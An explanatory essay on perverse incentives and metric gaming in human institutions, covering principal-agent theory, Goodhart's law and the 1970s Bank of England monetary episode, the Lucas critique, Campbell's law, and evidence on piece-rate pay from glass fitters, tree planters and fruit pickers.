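# Perverse incentives and metric gaming in human institutions

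## Measures, incentives and gaming: the basic terms

A perverse incentive is a reward or punishment that leads people to act against the purpose it was meant to serve. In metric gaming, a common form of the problem, an employer, ministry or regulator pays, ranks or punishes people by a number, and some of them improve the number without improving what it stands for. Economists study this as a problem of contracts, education researchers as a problem of test scores, and scholars of public administration as a problem of government targets. Their terms overlap but don't quite match, so this section starts by defining a few.

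The example here is an imaginary telephone helpline run by a company that sells home internet connections. Customers call when something does not work, and the company wants their problems solved. It pays its advisers a basic wage plus a small sum for each call they close. An adviser closes a call by ending it and ticking a box.

### Principal, agent and measure

The company is the principal, the party that wants something done and sets the reward. Each adviser is an agent, the party that does the work and responds to the reward. The economist Stephen Ross described agency in 1973 as one of the oldest forms of social interaction and thought that nearly all contracts contain elements of it. Economists use both terms broadly. In *The Economics of Agency* (1984), Kenneth Arrow called the patient a principal and the doctor an agent. He even called a careless driver the agent of the person he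 hits, though he admitted that this was an odd use of the word.

The company's goal is to solve callers' problems. The number of closed calls is a measure, which is a number that stands for a goal nobody can observe fully. A target is a value of a measure to which the principal attaches a reward or punishment, such as 400 closed calls a month. Incentive strength is how much the agent's reward changes when the measure changes by one unit. On the helpline it is the payment per closed call, so doubling that payment doubles the incentive strength, and a flat wage makes it zero. If the company instead pays a single bonus to everyone who reaches 400, then 400 is a threshold, a value at which the reward jumps. An adviser who has closed 399 calls gets the whole bonus for closing one more and nothing extra for any call after that.

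Arrow's explanation of why a company that wants solved problems would pay for closed calls starts from two things a principal may be unable to see. One is hidden action, which here means how carefully an adviser listens and thinks. The company cannot work this out from the result, because the result also depends on other things. Some faults clear up by themselves, and some come from a broken cable that no adviser could fix over the phone.

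The other is hidden information. Within a minute or so the adviser knows whether a customer needs to restart a router or rewire a house. The company does not. It could record every call, and so see exactly what the adviser did, and still not know whether that was the right thing to do for that customer. (Economists often call the two problems moral hazard and adverse selection. Arrow thought these terms, which come from insurance, fitted only special cases.)

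So the company has to pay for something it can see. It could telephone every customer a week later to ask whether the problem had gone, but that is expensive, and many customers would not pick up. The telephone system already counts closed calls. Arrow also argues that pay so often depends on one or two crude numbers partly because somebody has to write down a complicated formula, both sides have to understand it, and somebody has to check which of its terms apply. In his simple models, a principal does better by using every observation that carries information about the agent's effort, but real contracts use far fewer.

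Paying by a measure assumes that the part measured can stand for the whole, which Bevan and Hood (2006) call synecdoche in *What's Measured Is What Matters*, a study of targets in English public health care. They divide what a principal wants into a portion with good measures, a portion with poor measures, and a portion with no usable data, and set these apart from everything to which the principal gives lower priority. They also borrow a distinction between indicators that work as dials, which give readings one can act on, and indicators that work as tin openers, which only give a reason to look inside. The count of closed calls looks like a dial but is a tin opener, because if it drops by half, the company knows only that something has happened and must find out what. A company that pays by the count treats it as a dial and assumes that whatever it leaves out either does not matter or moves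 along with it. Bevan and Hood point out that this assumption is far from trivial even if no agent games the measure.

### Seven responses to a reward

Suppose the company raises what it pays per call, and the number of closed calls goes up. At least seven things could have caused the rise.

1. Advisers work harder. They learn the common faults by heart and pick up the phone sooner, and more customers get help.
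2. Advisers move effort away from what the company does not count. They stop writing notes for colleagues, stop helping newcomers, and cut their explanations short. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom built the classic model of this response in 1991, and a few invented figures for the helpline are enough to show how it can outweigh the extra work.
3. Advisers choose easy cases. A customer who says that the fault "comes and goes" may need an hour, so the adviser transfers her to another department or lets the line drop.
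4. Advisers shift results in time. With a bonus at 400 calls, someone who gets there on the 27th leaves finished cases open until the 1st, while someone stuck on 390 closes cases that need another day. And if the company sets next month's target from this month's count, everyone has a reason to hold back, which economists call the ratchet effect.
5. Advisers alter the records. They log calls that never took place.
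6. Advisers influence the measurer. They press the supervisor who checks the log to let doubtful entries through, or they lobby for a definition of "closed" that includes calls on which the customer gave up waiting. After that, the log is perfectly accurate.
7. Advisers create more of the rewarded thing for its own sake. They split a customer's three questions into three calls, or give half an answer so that she has to ring again.

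All seven raise the count, but only harder work clearly serves the goal. Some of the others may sometimes serve it too, since the notes for colleagues may have been pointless paperwork, and a specialist may be the right person for an intermittent fault. The categories also overlap in practice. An adviser who gives half an answer and then logs two successes has both created a call and altered a record. *Muddled, massaging, manœuvring or manipulated* (2008) sorts gaming in organisations into a two-by-two table and separates measuring results from reporting them, but acknowledges that a given case may not fit into one box.

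How people respond to a measure depends on motive as well as opportunity. Bevan and Hood describe four types of agent. "Saints" report their own failures without being asked. "Honest triers" do not volunteer bad news, but they do not manipulate the data either. "Reactive gamers" broadly share the principal's goals but game the measure when they have a reason and a chance. "Rational maniacs" do not share those goals and manipulate data to hide what they are doing. A principal who governs by targets assumes that saints and honest triers make up most of the workforce and that the target will not change this. Bevan and Hood worry more about the second assumption. An honest adviser who sees a colleague end calls early and earn more may become a reactive gamer.

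### Honest improvement, gaming and fraud

Gaming raises a measure by means that do not serve the goal, whether or not anyone breaks a rule, whereas honest improvement raises it by serving the goal. Bevan and Hood define gaming a little differently, as "reactive subversion", and include any drop in performance in areas without targets. Fraud is gaming that relies on deliberate deceit, such as an adviser logging a call that never happened. An adviser who splits three questions into three calls is also gaming the measure, though she has made no false statement and may have broken no rule. Inspection and punishment can deal with false entries, but where every entry is true the company has to change what it pays for.

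The line between gaming and honest improvement is harder to draw. Suppose the company tries to discourage half-answers by counting a call as closed only if the customer does not ring again within two days. An adviser resets a customer's connection and tells her to wait three days before ringing back. The connection may need three days to settle, so that the advice spares her a useless call, or it may need only an hour, and the adviser wants any second call to fall outside the two days. The adviser's words and the log entry are the same in both cases. To tell them apart, the company would need to know how long the connection takes to settle and why the adviser gave the advice, and it may know neither. The adviser may not be entirely clear about her own reasons.

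The company could check what advisers told customers before the two-day rule. If "wait three days" was already the usual advice, it is probably sound, but if nobody said it until the month the rule started, the company should be suspicious. Researchers who study gaming reason in much the same way.

### How researchers detect gaming

Bevan and Hood list four situations that look identical to a principal who sees only a report that a target was met: all may be well, agents may have done well on the measured part of their work at the expense of the unmeasured part, they may have produced good figures by acts at odds with the target's purpose, or they may have missed the target and falsified the data. Agents seldom disclose which of these happened, so researchers look for evidence. Zitzewitz (2012), in *Forensic Economics*, surveys such research, on subjects from cheating by teachers to unnecessary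 heart surgery.

One method is to compare the rewarded measure with an audit measure, a second measure of the same goal that carries no reward. The helpline could telephone a random sample of customers each month and ask whether their problem was solved. If closed calls rise by a quarter but the sample shows no more solved problems than before, most of the rise probably comes from calls closed without solving the problem. Education researchers compare pairs of tests in this way, and they use the term score inflation for a rise in scores that is larger than the rise in what the test is meant to measure.

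The comparison depends on the quality of the audit measure. Koretz and Béguin (2010) point out in *Self-Monitoring Assessments for Educational Accountability Systems* that a suitable second test often does not exist, or covers somewhat different material, or uses a different scale. Pupils may not try hard on a test without consequences, and different pupils may take the two tests. Koretz and Béguin propose placing audit questions inside the rewarded test. *Auditing for Score Inflation Using Self-Monitoring Assessments* reports the first three trials, all in mathematics. The audit questions worked as expected in many instances, even though the design was heavily biased towards finding too little inflation. On the helpline, advisers may also hear about the follow-up calls and coach customers on what to answer, and then both measures would rise together.

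A gap between two sources need not mean gaming, since they may differ for other reasons. The evidence is much stronger when the gap grows with the reward, as in a study of snowfall summarised by Eric Zitzewitz (2013). Ski resorts reported more snow than government weather stations did, which might have an innocent explanation. But the difference widened at weekends, especially for resorts within driving distance of a large city, and the weather does not follow the working week.

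Where there is a threshold, researchers can look for results bunched at or just above it. For the bonus at 400 calls, they can plot how many advisers closed 380 calls, 381, 382 and so on. Without the bonus, the plot should be fairly smooth. Researchers estimate that smooth curve from the results well away from 400, then extend it across the range they left out. If many more advisers than the curve predicts closed 400 calls or slightly more, and fewer closed slightly under 400, they have responded to the bonus. Bevan and Hood add that results can bunch from above as well as below, since agents who used to exceed the target have no reason to keep doing so.

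Bunching is good evidence that people respond to a threshold but poor evidence of how they respond. An adviser with 397 calls may have reached 400 by honestly helping three more customers on her last afternoon. Bunching may also have another cause. Hsu (2020), in *Bunching*, lecture notes on the method, warns that it misleads if another policy changes at the same point, as it would if 400 calls also excused an adviser from weekend shifts. People also write down round numbers more often than they occur. When advisers face the same threshold every month, cases they hold back in March turn up in April, so the bonus can distort results far from 400, including those the researcher used to draw the smooth curve. If the company pays the same sum for every call, there is no threshold, so gaming can be widespread without any bunching.

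The remaining method is to watch what happens when a target is introduced, removed, or applied in only one place. *A General Test of Gaming*, by the economists Courty and Marschke, makes this a formal test by checking whether the correlation between the measure and the true goal falls once the measure is rewarded. Before the company paid for closed calls, the advisers who closed the most probably tended to be the ones who solved the most problems. Once it paid, advisers who had learnt to hang up early rose to the top of the list, and the link between closed calls and solved problems weakened. Goodhart's law and Campbell's law express the same idea in general terms. A high correlation beforehand doesn't show that the measure will resist gaming, because nobody yet had a reason to exploit the difference between the measure and the goal.

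A fall in correlation does not by itself establish gaming. Sloof and van Praag (2014), in *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures*, explain that agents may be doing useful work in the wrong proportions. To separate this from gaming, they follow Courty and Marschke in looking at the covariance, which reflects how widely the two quantities vary as well as how closely they move together. If the covariance falls although overall incentives have not weakened, gaming is the remaining explanation under the model, provided nothing else has changed.

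Other things usually change when an organisation adopts a new measure, so a weaker link between the measure and its goal may not be due to gaming. A company may choose the number of closed calls as its measure because it tracked solved problems unusually well last year. Some of that was luck, so the link weakens the next year even if nobody games the measure. Sloof and van Praag address this by matching each firm that adopted a new measure with a similar firm that did not, and comparing how the two changed. Government policy sometimes creates such a comparison by accident. England published ratings of its health care organisations and attached sanctions to them while the other countries of the United Kingdom did not, which Bevan and Hood treat as a natural experiment.

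The test has a more basic limitation: it needs some measure of the true goal in both periods, which the principal often lacks. Comparisons between places can also mislead. If the company pays for closed calls in Leeds but not in Cardiff, and Leeds advisers pass their hardest callers on to Cardiff, then Cardiff's figures get worse and Leeds looks better than it is. Dropping the payment is also informative, though advisers may keep the habits they formed under it. Gaming can also start before a target is introduced. If advisers already knew that managers promoted people with high counts, they had reason to hang up early long before the payment began, and a comparison of before and after will underestimate the gaming.

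## Goodhart's law, the Lucas critique and Campbell's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, coined the best-known saying about measures that lose their meaning under pressure. He was describing British monetary policy in the early 1970s, when a statistical relationship that the Bank had hoped to use to guide policy broke down. The economist Robert Lucas and the psychologist Donald Campbell made related arguments in the same few years. Campbell wrote mostly about people who cheated or tried to move the measure. Lucas's argument involves no such behavior, although people often treat the three as one law.

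### Competition and Credit Control

In the later 1960s the Bank of England restrained borrowing by capping bank lending. The large high-street banks, or clearing banks, also ran a cartel that fixed their interest rates. Officials thought that the caps stifled competition and pushed business towards less efficient lenders, and in May 1971 the Bank proposed to abolish both the caps and the cartel. *The Money Study Group at Fifty and Counting* (Chrystal and Capie, 2020) describes the replacement, known as Competition and Credit Control. Every bank would hold certain reserve assets worth at least 12.5% of its sterling deposits, and the Bank could order banks to lodge extra "special deposits" with it. Otherwise it would rely on changes in interest rates.

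Clearing banks already had to keep liquid assets (cash and things they could quickly turn into cash) worth 28% of their deposits. Needham (2011), in *Financial Deregulation in the early 1970s*, calls that ratio easy to "window dress". Goodhart (2014), in *Competition and Credit Control*, describes two ways round such a rule, and invented figures show how they work. Suppose a bank has £100 million of deposits, £28 million of liquid assets and £72 million of loans. Its customers then buy £3 million of bonds from the government with money from their accounts. The bank now has £97 million of deposits and £25 million of liquid assets, a ratio of just under 26%. To get back to 28% by lending less, it would have to call in nearly £8 million of loans.

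It can avoid this by changing the form of its loans. Commercial bills, which are companies' short-term IOUs, counted as liquid assets, but overdrafts did not. If the bank makes bills a little cheaper than overdrafts and customers switch £2.2 million of their borrowing to bills, the ratio returns to 28% while customers owe as much as before. Or the bank can restore its original balance sheet by offering a better interest rate, attracting £3 million of new deposits and holding all of it in liquid assets.

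Goodhart thought bidding for deposits was the more serious problem. Until 1971 banks had little reason to do it, because the ceilings limited their lending and the cartel fixed their deposit rates. The reform removed both restrictions. When the Bank then called for special deposits, banks short of funds bid up the rates they paid on large deposits but were slow to raise their lending rates. At times in 1972 and 1973 big companies could earn more on a deposit than they paid on an overdraft, so they borrowed from one bank and deposited the money in another. Officials called this the merry-go-round. It increased both loans and deposits but had little effect on spending, so calls for special deposits, which were meant to slow the growth of money, sometimes sped it up.

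### The link that broke

The Bank watched two measures of money. M1 was roughly cash plus current accounts, and M3 also included interest-bearing deposits. Its economists estimated equations of this general form:

log M* = a + b·log Y + c·log P − d·log(1 + r)

Here M* is the amount of money people want to hold, Y is real income, P is the price level and r is the interest rate on something they could hold instead, such as bonds. The equations also included the assumption that people close a fixed share of the gap between actual and desired holdings each quarter. If the coefficients stay constant, the Bank can solve the equation for the interest rate that goes with a chosen growth of money. In 1972 a Bank economist, L. D. D. Price, concluded that such equations were accurate enough "to be a useful guide for monetary policy".

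The Bank's next study of the subject, in 1974, was much less confident. Hacche's *The demand for money in the United Kingdom* fitted the equations to data from late 1963 to the third quarter of 1971 and used them to forecast the next ten quarters. The M3 forecasts were too low in nine of the ten quarters, and eight of those nine misses were more than twice the equation's standard error. Only two of the M1 misses were that large. Over the period M1 grew by about 20% and M3 by about 75%.

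Hacche blamed the reform. Clearing banks were now competing for large deposits, and the old equations left out the interest they paid on them. Adding it improved the fit but explained only part of the error. The economists Artis and Lewis argued instead that people were temporarily holding more money than they wanted. Hacche replied that such a surplus should have appeared in M1 as well, and that companies with too much money would hardly have been borrowing so heavily.

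By then the government had already acted on M3, and the clearest case of gaming in this episode was by the authorities themselves. In November 1973 the prime minister, Edward Heath, wanted slower money growth without higher interest rates, and Goodhart wrote a memo proposing what became the "corset". He suggested letting each bank's interest-bearing deposits grow by 1% a month and requiring it to deposit 30% of any excess at the Bank without interest. He expected borrowers whom the banks turned away to mostly find credit elsewhere, so the scheme would improve the statistics with little effect on the economy. He called it "a cosmetic job". A version of the corset operated for most of the period until June 1980.

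### Goodhart's sentence

In 1975 Goodhart described this experience at a conference of the Reserve Bank of Australia in Sydney. His paper, reprinted as Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience "troublesome and at times unhappy". It also stated his law that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted on a blog, he calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, without deeper analysis. He had noticed that central banks targeted the kind of money whose past link to incomes had been steadiest, and that this link then broke down more than the others.

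Britain fits Goodhart's law less well than one would expect, because the British equation for M3 had failed by 1972, before the country published any monetary targets. *British Monetary Targets, 1976 to 1987* (Hotson, 2010) dates the first published British target to July 1976. Even West Germany, which pioneered such targets, began only in late 1974.

The end of the ceilings and the cartel explains more. Under the cartel the gap between lending and deposit rates had been constant, so no equation fitted to those years could show what would happen when the gap changed. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, points out that a regularity can be genuine and still depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected. M1, which the reform affected least, stayed fairly close to what its equation predicted. Canada abolished its bank cartel in 1967 and had a similar surge in broad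 money.

Goodhart had half expected the break. In February 1971 he advised the Bank to watch M1, because the reform might shift large sums into M3 without meaning much for the economy. The Bank toned this down in the paper it sent to the Treasury, and added that ceilings had had no detectable effect on M3, which suggested that removing them would have none either. Control pressure also did some damage, since calls for special deposits helped to drive the merry-go-round. But banks could respond that way only because the reform had freed them to, and the companies that took part did so for profit, since nobody paid or punished them for the level of M3.

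Britain adopted targets for broad money anyway. The Labour government set one for M3 in July 1976 and, in December, one for a sterling-only version as part of an agreement with the International Monetary Fund. The Conservatives announced targets for several years ahead in April 1980 and cut interest rates three months later, although money was still growing faster than planned. They stopped publishing targets in 1987. These overshoots don't test Goodhart's law, because there was no stable relationship for the targets to break. Two Bank economists had reported internally in 1977 that they could find "no obvious simple, single equation" for M3. Some officials wanted a target for other reasons. Kit McMahon, a Bank director quoted by Needham, wrote in 1975 that a published target would put "a tighter rope around the Chancellor's neck" on public spending.

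### The Lucas critique

In his 1976 critique, Lucas objected to the way governments used economic models to compare policies. The models assumed that relationships estimated under past policies would hold under new ones. But these relationships come from people's decisions, which depend on their expectations, and those expectations depend on policy.

The Phillips curve is the standard example. It is the observed tendency for unemployment to be low when inflation is high. Suppose that unemployment is normally 5%, and that it falls below this only when inflation turns out higher than people expected, by half a point for each point of surprise:

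u = 5 − 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

If the central bank aims for 2% inflation and misses at random in both directions, people will expect 2%. An economist who studies those years will find that the unemployment rate follows the line u = 6 − 0.5 × inflation. This suggests that 6% inflation would bring unemployment down to 3%, so the central bank aims for 6%. Once people expect 6%, the line becomes u = 8 − 0.5 × inflation, because its intercept is 5 plus half the inflation rate that the bank is aiming for. At 6% inflation, unemployment is then 5%, as it was before.

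The same thing happens with more complicated policies. If the central bank aims for m plus a fraction k of last year's inflation, and people know this, the equation becomes:

u = (5 + 0.5m) − 0.5 × inflation + 0.5k × last year's inflation

Both the constant and the coefficient on last year's inflation now depend on the bank's policy rule, so changing the rule changes the equation. More data from the old regime would only give more precise estimates of the old values.

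Chrystal and Capie quote the editors of a 1971 conference volume, who had already written that the British Phillips curve "clearly does not fit the recent facts", since unemployment and inflation were both high. A change in expectations would explain this, but the poor fit does not prove Lucas right. Goodhart (1992), in *The Objectives for, and Conduct of, Monetary Policy in the 1990s*, writes that nearly all central banks had converted to "pragmatic monetarism" by the end of the 1970s, and connects this with the view that the longer-term curve was vertical, meaning that higher inflation does not lastingly reduce unemployment.

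The workers and firms in this example are only trying to be right about prices, not to game anything. Goodhart says that his law contains the core of Lucas's critique but is broader, because authorities that set a target may change their own behaviour, or overlook manipulation by others, so that they can claim success.

### Campbell's two claims

*Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (Campbell, 1976) discusses how to evaluate social programmes. Campbell presented a version of it in Hungary in 1974, before Goodhart spoke in Sydney. It offers two "pessimistic laws". The more officials use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures", and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is supposed to monitor.

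Police clearance rates, the share of reported crimes that the police solve, illustrate both. Campbell took the case from the sociologist Jerome Skolnick. Officers under pressure to raise the rate could leave a complaint unrecorded until they had solved it, which falsified the number. They could also bargain with a burglar whom they had caught in the act. The more unsolved burglaries he confessed to, the lighter his sentence, and Skolnick believed that many such confessions were false. Here the number had corrupted justice as well, since a man who admitted to more crimes got less punishment. (Campbell also cites Nixon's crackdown on crime, which he thought had mainly corrupted the crime figures.)

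In Texarkana, on the border of Texas and Arkansas, schools hired contractors to teach children who had fallen behind, and paid them according to each pupil's gain on an achievement test. The contractors taught the answers to questions that would be on the final test. They argued that they had done what they were paid to do, because the agreed goal was to raise scores on that test. An outside evaluator exposed them. Campbell thought that achievement tests might well be good indicators when teachers aim at general competence, but that they lose this value once the scores become the goal.

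Campbell's third case is the Vietnam War. Early estimates of enemy casualties were unbelievably large, so the US military began to count only bodies left on the battlefield, a more cautious figure that could be checked. It then judged battalions by the count, which gave units a new goal of having bodies to count, and in a guerrilla war it was often unclear who was a combatant. Campbell even says that Lieutenant William Calley was "merely engaged in getting bodies to count" when he took part in the massacre of villagers at My Lai. That is a lot to blame on one indicator, and Campbell gives no evidence about Calley's motives. But the case does show that judging people by a number can distort their work even when the number is accurate.

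Campbell admitted that his evidence was "predominantly anecdotal". He picked cases in which something had gone wrong, so they show that both kinds of corruption happen but reveal little about how often. He also claimed that more use of an indicator brings more corruption, but none of his cases varies the amount of use while holding other things equal. His comparison of Chicago's voting figures with its census figures comes closest. Jobs, money and power depended on the votes, and people distrusted the count despite elaborate safeguards. They trusted the census, which had few safeguards and little political use.

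Campbell thought some indicators were "relatively immune to distortion", including the census and the US cost-of-living index, and wanted researchers to study how the institutions behind them worked. The Bureau of Labor Statistics compiles that index and also publishes the monthly employment figures. On 1 August 2025 President Trump dismissed its commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, hours after the bureau reported weak job growth and sharply reduced its estimates for the two previous months. He said the figures were rigged but gave no evidence, and critics said he was punishing the bureau for bad news. The dismissal shows that the head of an agency with a strong reputation can lose her post straight after publishing unwelcome numbers, which is the kind of pressure Campbell had in mind. It does not show that anybody altered a figure, and it concerned jobs, not prices.

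### Earlier and later wordings

Campbell cited V. F. Ridgway's 1956 essay on the harmful effects of performance measures, which came out two decades before his own paper. Campbell assumed that using several imperfect indicators would reduce the problem, but Ridgway had doubted it.

The most commonly quoted wording of Goodhart's law comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in a 1997 article on audit in British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." According to McIntyre (2000), she was following Keith Hoskin, who had applied the law to accountability in general a year earlier. Her version is easier to remember but makes a stronger claim, since read literally it means that every measure made into a target is ruined. Goodhart wrote that regularities "tend" to collapse, and Campbell that corruption grows with use, so their versions allow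 for a target that harms a measure without ruining it.

### Four ways for a measure and a goal to part

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms, which often occur together. The simplest, which they call regressional, arises because anyone who selects for a high score selects partly for whatever else went into the score, such as luck. Suppose that an adviser's score is her true value plus independent noise, and that both follow the same normal distribution with a mean of zero. If she scores 40, her expected value is 20, half her score. When the two normal distributions have different variances, the fraction is the variance of value divided by the variance of the score, so if noise has a quarter of the variance of value, it is 80%. This shortfall occurs even if no adviser games the score, and picking high scorers still beats picking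 at random. Manheim and Garrabrant regard the shortfall as unavoidable with any inexact measure.

In the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, the measure tracks the goal within the observed range but diverges from it beyond that range. A wind gauge may be accurate up to the speed it was designed for and read too low in a hurricane. A relationship that looks like a straight line over a short range may turn out to be a curve.

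In the causal variant of Goodhart's law, the principal's own action changes the relationship. For example, a planner who uses wind measurements to choose a site and then fills it with windmills will slow the wind there. The Phillips curve is another example, as is most of what happened to M3 after 1971.

The adversarial variant requires another party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two cases. In the first, which they consider closest to Campbell's law, agents exploit a measure they know the principal will use. In the second, the principal has tied the agents' reward to the measure, as with the Texarkana contractors. If the schools had renewed only the contractor with the largest gains, they would have selected for both coaching and luck. A longer test would have reduced the luck but done little about the coaching. Keeping the questions secret would have made it harder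 to teach the answers, but the luckiest contractor would still have had an advantage.

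## Paying for a measured result

Paying people by results is costly when luck affects those results, even if nobody games the measure. In economists' standard model of this cost, the agent has one task, and the measure differs from what the principal wants only by chance.

### Effort, luck and a share of output

Suppose the helpline company could count exactly what it wants, the problems an adviser solves, and that each is worth one unit of money to it. Her output is her effort, e, plus luck, which averages zero and has variance s². The company sees output but not effort. It pays her a fixed sum, a, and a share, b, of what she produces:

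pay = a + b × (e + luck)

Effort costs her c·e²/2, so each extra unit is harder than the one before. She also dislikes risk, and luck gives her pay a variance of b²s². The usual assumption is that she would give up r·b²·s²/2 of certain pay to be rid of this uncertainty, where r measures how much she minds it. (This is exact if luck follows a normal distribution and her dislike of risk does not change with her income.) The job is then worth this much to her:

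a + b·e − c·e²/2 − r·b²·s²/2

One more unit of effort earns her b and costs her c·e. She works until the two are equal, so e = b/c. Doubling the share b therefore doubles her effort. Raising the fixed sum doesn't change her effort, because she gets that money however hard she works.

The fixed sum matters for a different reason. She will take the job only if it is worth at least as much to her as her best alternative, a condition that economists call the participation constraint. The company sets a just high enough to meet it, which means that it ends up paying for both her effort and her risk. Its profit is:

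b/c − b²/(2c) − r·b²·s²/2 − the value of her alternative

If the company raises b a little, output rises at the rate 1/c, the cost of effort at the rate b/c and the cost of risk at the rate r·b·s². Profit is highest where the gain equals the two costs, and solving for b gives the best share:

b = 1/(1 + r·c·s²)

With c = 1, the results for three levels of risk are:

| r·s² | Best share b | Effort | Cost of effort | Cost of risk | Left for both sides |
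|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/32 | 3/32 | 1/8 |

Without risk, the adviser should keep everything she produces and the company should make its money by charging her for the job. In *Personnel Economics*, a review of research on pay and employment, Lazear and Oyer (2007) give the example of taxi drivers who rent a cab for a shift and keep the fares. Such jobs are rare. When r·s² is 1, a company that still set b = 1 would get twice the effort it gets at b = 1/2, but effort and risk would cost 1/2 each and use up the whole output.

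### What else belongs in the contract

A company can sometimes measure part of the luck that affects a result. Suppose that r and c are both 1 and that luck has a variance of 3, of which 2 comes from network outages. If the company logs its outages, it can adjust each adviser's count for them. This reduces the variance to 1, raises the best share from 1/4 to 1/2, and doubles the amount the two sides have to divide. The adjustment makes an adviser's count a better measure of her effort, even though the log alone contains no information about how hard she worked.

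In *Moral Hazard and Observability* (1979), Bengt Holmström derived the general condition under which an extra signal improves on a contract that depends on the outcome alone. The signal must carry information about effort that the outcome does not already contain. *Information in moral hazard* (2025), a set of Duke University lecture notes, gives the example of a signal that fails the condition because it is just output with extra noise. If a clerk copies out the adviser's count and makes random mistakes, paying the adviser partly by the copy only adds risk.

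Even a weak signal is worth using if it passes the informativeness test, because the cost of risk grows with the square of the weight on the signal. A very small weight therefore adds almost no risk but still adds some motivation. As a shortcut, the original proof checks only whether the agent would gain by changing her effort slightly. She may be more tempted to stop working altogether, and *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* (2018) gives a revised condition that allows for such large changes.

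### Windscreens

Safelite Glass, the largest installer of car glass in the United States, paid its fitters by the hour until January 1994. Over the next year and a half it moved them to piece rates of about $20 per piece of glass, with a guaranteed minimum of roughly $11 an hour. Lazear (1996), in *Performance Pay and Productivity*, used the company's records of 3,707 fitters over 19 months. Since fitters switched at different times, he could compare those on piece rates with those still on hourly pay in the same month.

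Output per fitter was 0.36 higher on a logarithmic scale under piece rates. When Lazear compared each fitter only with himself, the gain was 0.20. A little over half of the gain therefore came from the same people fitting more glass, and the rest mostly from changes in who worked there. Lazear treated these numbers as gains of 36% and 20%, but log differences understate percentage gains of this size, and the exact figures are 43% and 22%. That probably explains most of the difference between his 36% and the 44% total in the published version (Lazear 2000).

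The participation constraint helps explain why the workforce changed. An hourly wage with one minimum standard pays the best fitters no more than the worst, so the best have reason to look elsewhere. Piece rates made the job worth more to them and, because of the guarantee, left it about as attractive to the slowest. After the switch more people quit overall, but the productive fitters became less likely to leave relative to the slow ones. Paid sick leave fell by almost 60%, almost entirely because people who took a lot of it left and people who took little replaced them. The evidence on new recruits is weaker. Fitters hired after the change installed 3.00 pieces a day on piece rates, against 3.17 for longer-serving staff, and Lazear has to argue that inexperience more than accounts for the difference.

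Fitters who earn more by working faster may work carelessly. At Safelite, most bad work soon showed up as a broken windscreen, and the records identified the fitter. He had to replace it in his own time and pay for the new glass before he got any more paid jobs. Under a second system, the company gave the unpaid repair to a randomly chosen worker in the same shop, so that colleagues would press a careless fitter to improve or resign. Lazear's 1996 account of these penalties gives no defect rates, so it doesn't show whether fitters were careful.

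The study was not an experiment. New managers had taken over before the switch to piece rates, and areas with lower wages switched first. Comparing fitters within the same month controls for anything that affected the whole company, such as storms, but not for a local manager who made several improvements at once. Novelty is a less convincing explanation because the measured gain was larger after a year than at the start, though slow fitters leaving may have contributed to that growth.

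### Trees

Shearer (2004), in *Piece Rates, Fixed Wages and Incentives*, avoided these problems by assigning pay at random. He worked with a firm in British Columbia that replants logged land and normally pays its planters per tree. Nine men, chosen at random, worked an equal number of days on a fixed wage and on a piece rate of 17 to 20 cents a tree, over three blocks of land. To keep their behaviour normal, the firm did not tell them about the experiment and said instead that it had not yet agreed a price per tree for some of the land.

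The nine tree planters in Shearer's study planted an average of 1,256 trees a day on piece rates and 1,037 on fixed wages. Shearer estimates the gain at about 20%, with a standard error of roughly two percentage points, and the firm's checks showed no difference in quality. All of them planted more on piece rates, though one planted only 15 more trees a day. The gain varied with the ground, from 8% on one block to 31% on another.

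This is close to the 22% at Safelite for fitters compared with themselves, which makes it more likely that the Safelite figure is real. But in the one-task model, effort should be zero when b = 0, and the planters on fixed wages still planted more than a thousand trees a day. Supervisors were watching them, and the firm could choose not to keep anyone who did little. The formula is better at predicting how effort changes with b than how hard people work at a given b.

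The 20% rise in output also saves the firm less than 20%. Trees cost the firm 18.6 cents each in wages under piece rates and 21.4 cents under fixed wages, but the fixed wage was higher than it needed to be for the amount of work planters did. Shearer estimates that a permanent fixed wage, set just high enough to get the same effort, would raise the cost per tree by only 2.7% over piece rates. The difference is small because planters work harder on piece rates and want compensation for it. They may also tire. *Fixed Wages, Piece Rates, and Intertemporal Productivity*, another study of planters in the province, found that output fell by 3% to 5% over consecutive days of work under piece rates but did not fall under fixed wages.

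### Fruit

People who work side by side share the same weather and ground, so their colleagues' results are an extra signal of how hard each of them worked. Holmström's condition therefore favours paying them relative to one another. *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives* (Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul, 2005) compared fruit pickers' productivity under relative pay and under piece rates. Under relative pay, each fast picker reduced what the others earned. The average picker was at least 50% more productive under piece rates.

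Bandiera and colleagues found that the pickers had been holding back to protect one another's pay, especially when they worked alongside friends, but only where they could watch each other. A picker motivated only by concern for his friends would have slowed down unobserved as well, so some fear of what colleagues might do was probably involved. In the standard proof, the signal is only information, and nobody reacts to its use. Here, the principal's use of the signal gave workers a reason to keep everyone's output low.

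Firms seem to use relative pay much less than the theory recommends. Edmans (2014), in *The Value of Informativeness for Contracting*, describes it as generally absent. Lazear and Oyer find surprisingly little evidence that companies adjust chief executives' pay for competitors' results, even though a company's own results and its competitors' are easy to observe and chief executives could hardly agree to work more slowly, as field workers might.

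### How typical are these gains?

Workers who fit glass, plant trees or pick fruit can raise their count by moving faster. VoxEU's *How financial incentives affect performance* summarises a much wider body of evidence from economics experiments, a 2022 meta-analysis by Cala and colleagues. The meta-analysis pools 1,568 estimates and corrects for publication bias, the tendency of striking results to be published more often than dull ones. After the correction, the effect of financial incentives in field experiments is negligible and statistically insignificant in every context, while a tiny effect remains in laboratory experiments. The effect is slightly smaller for school grades and charitable behaviour than for performance in games and work.

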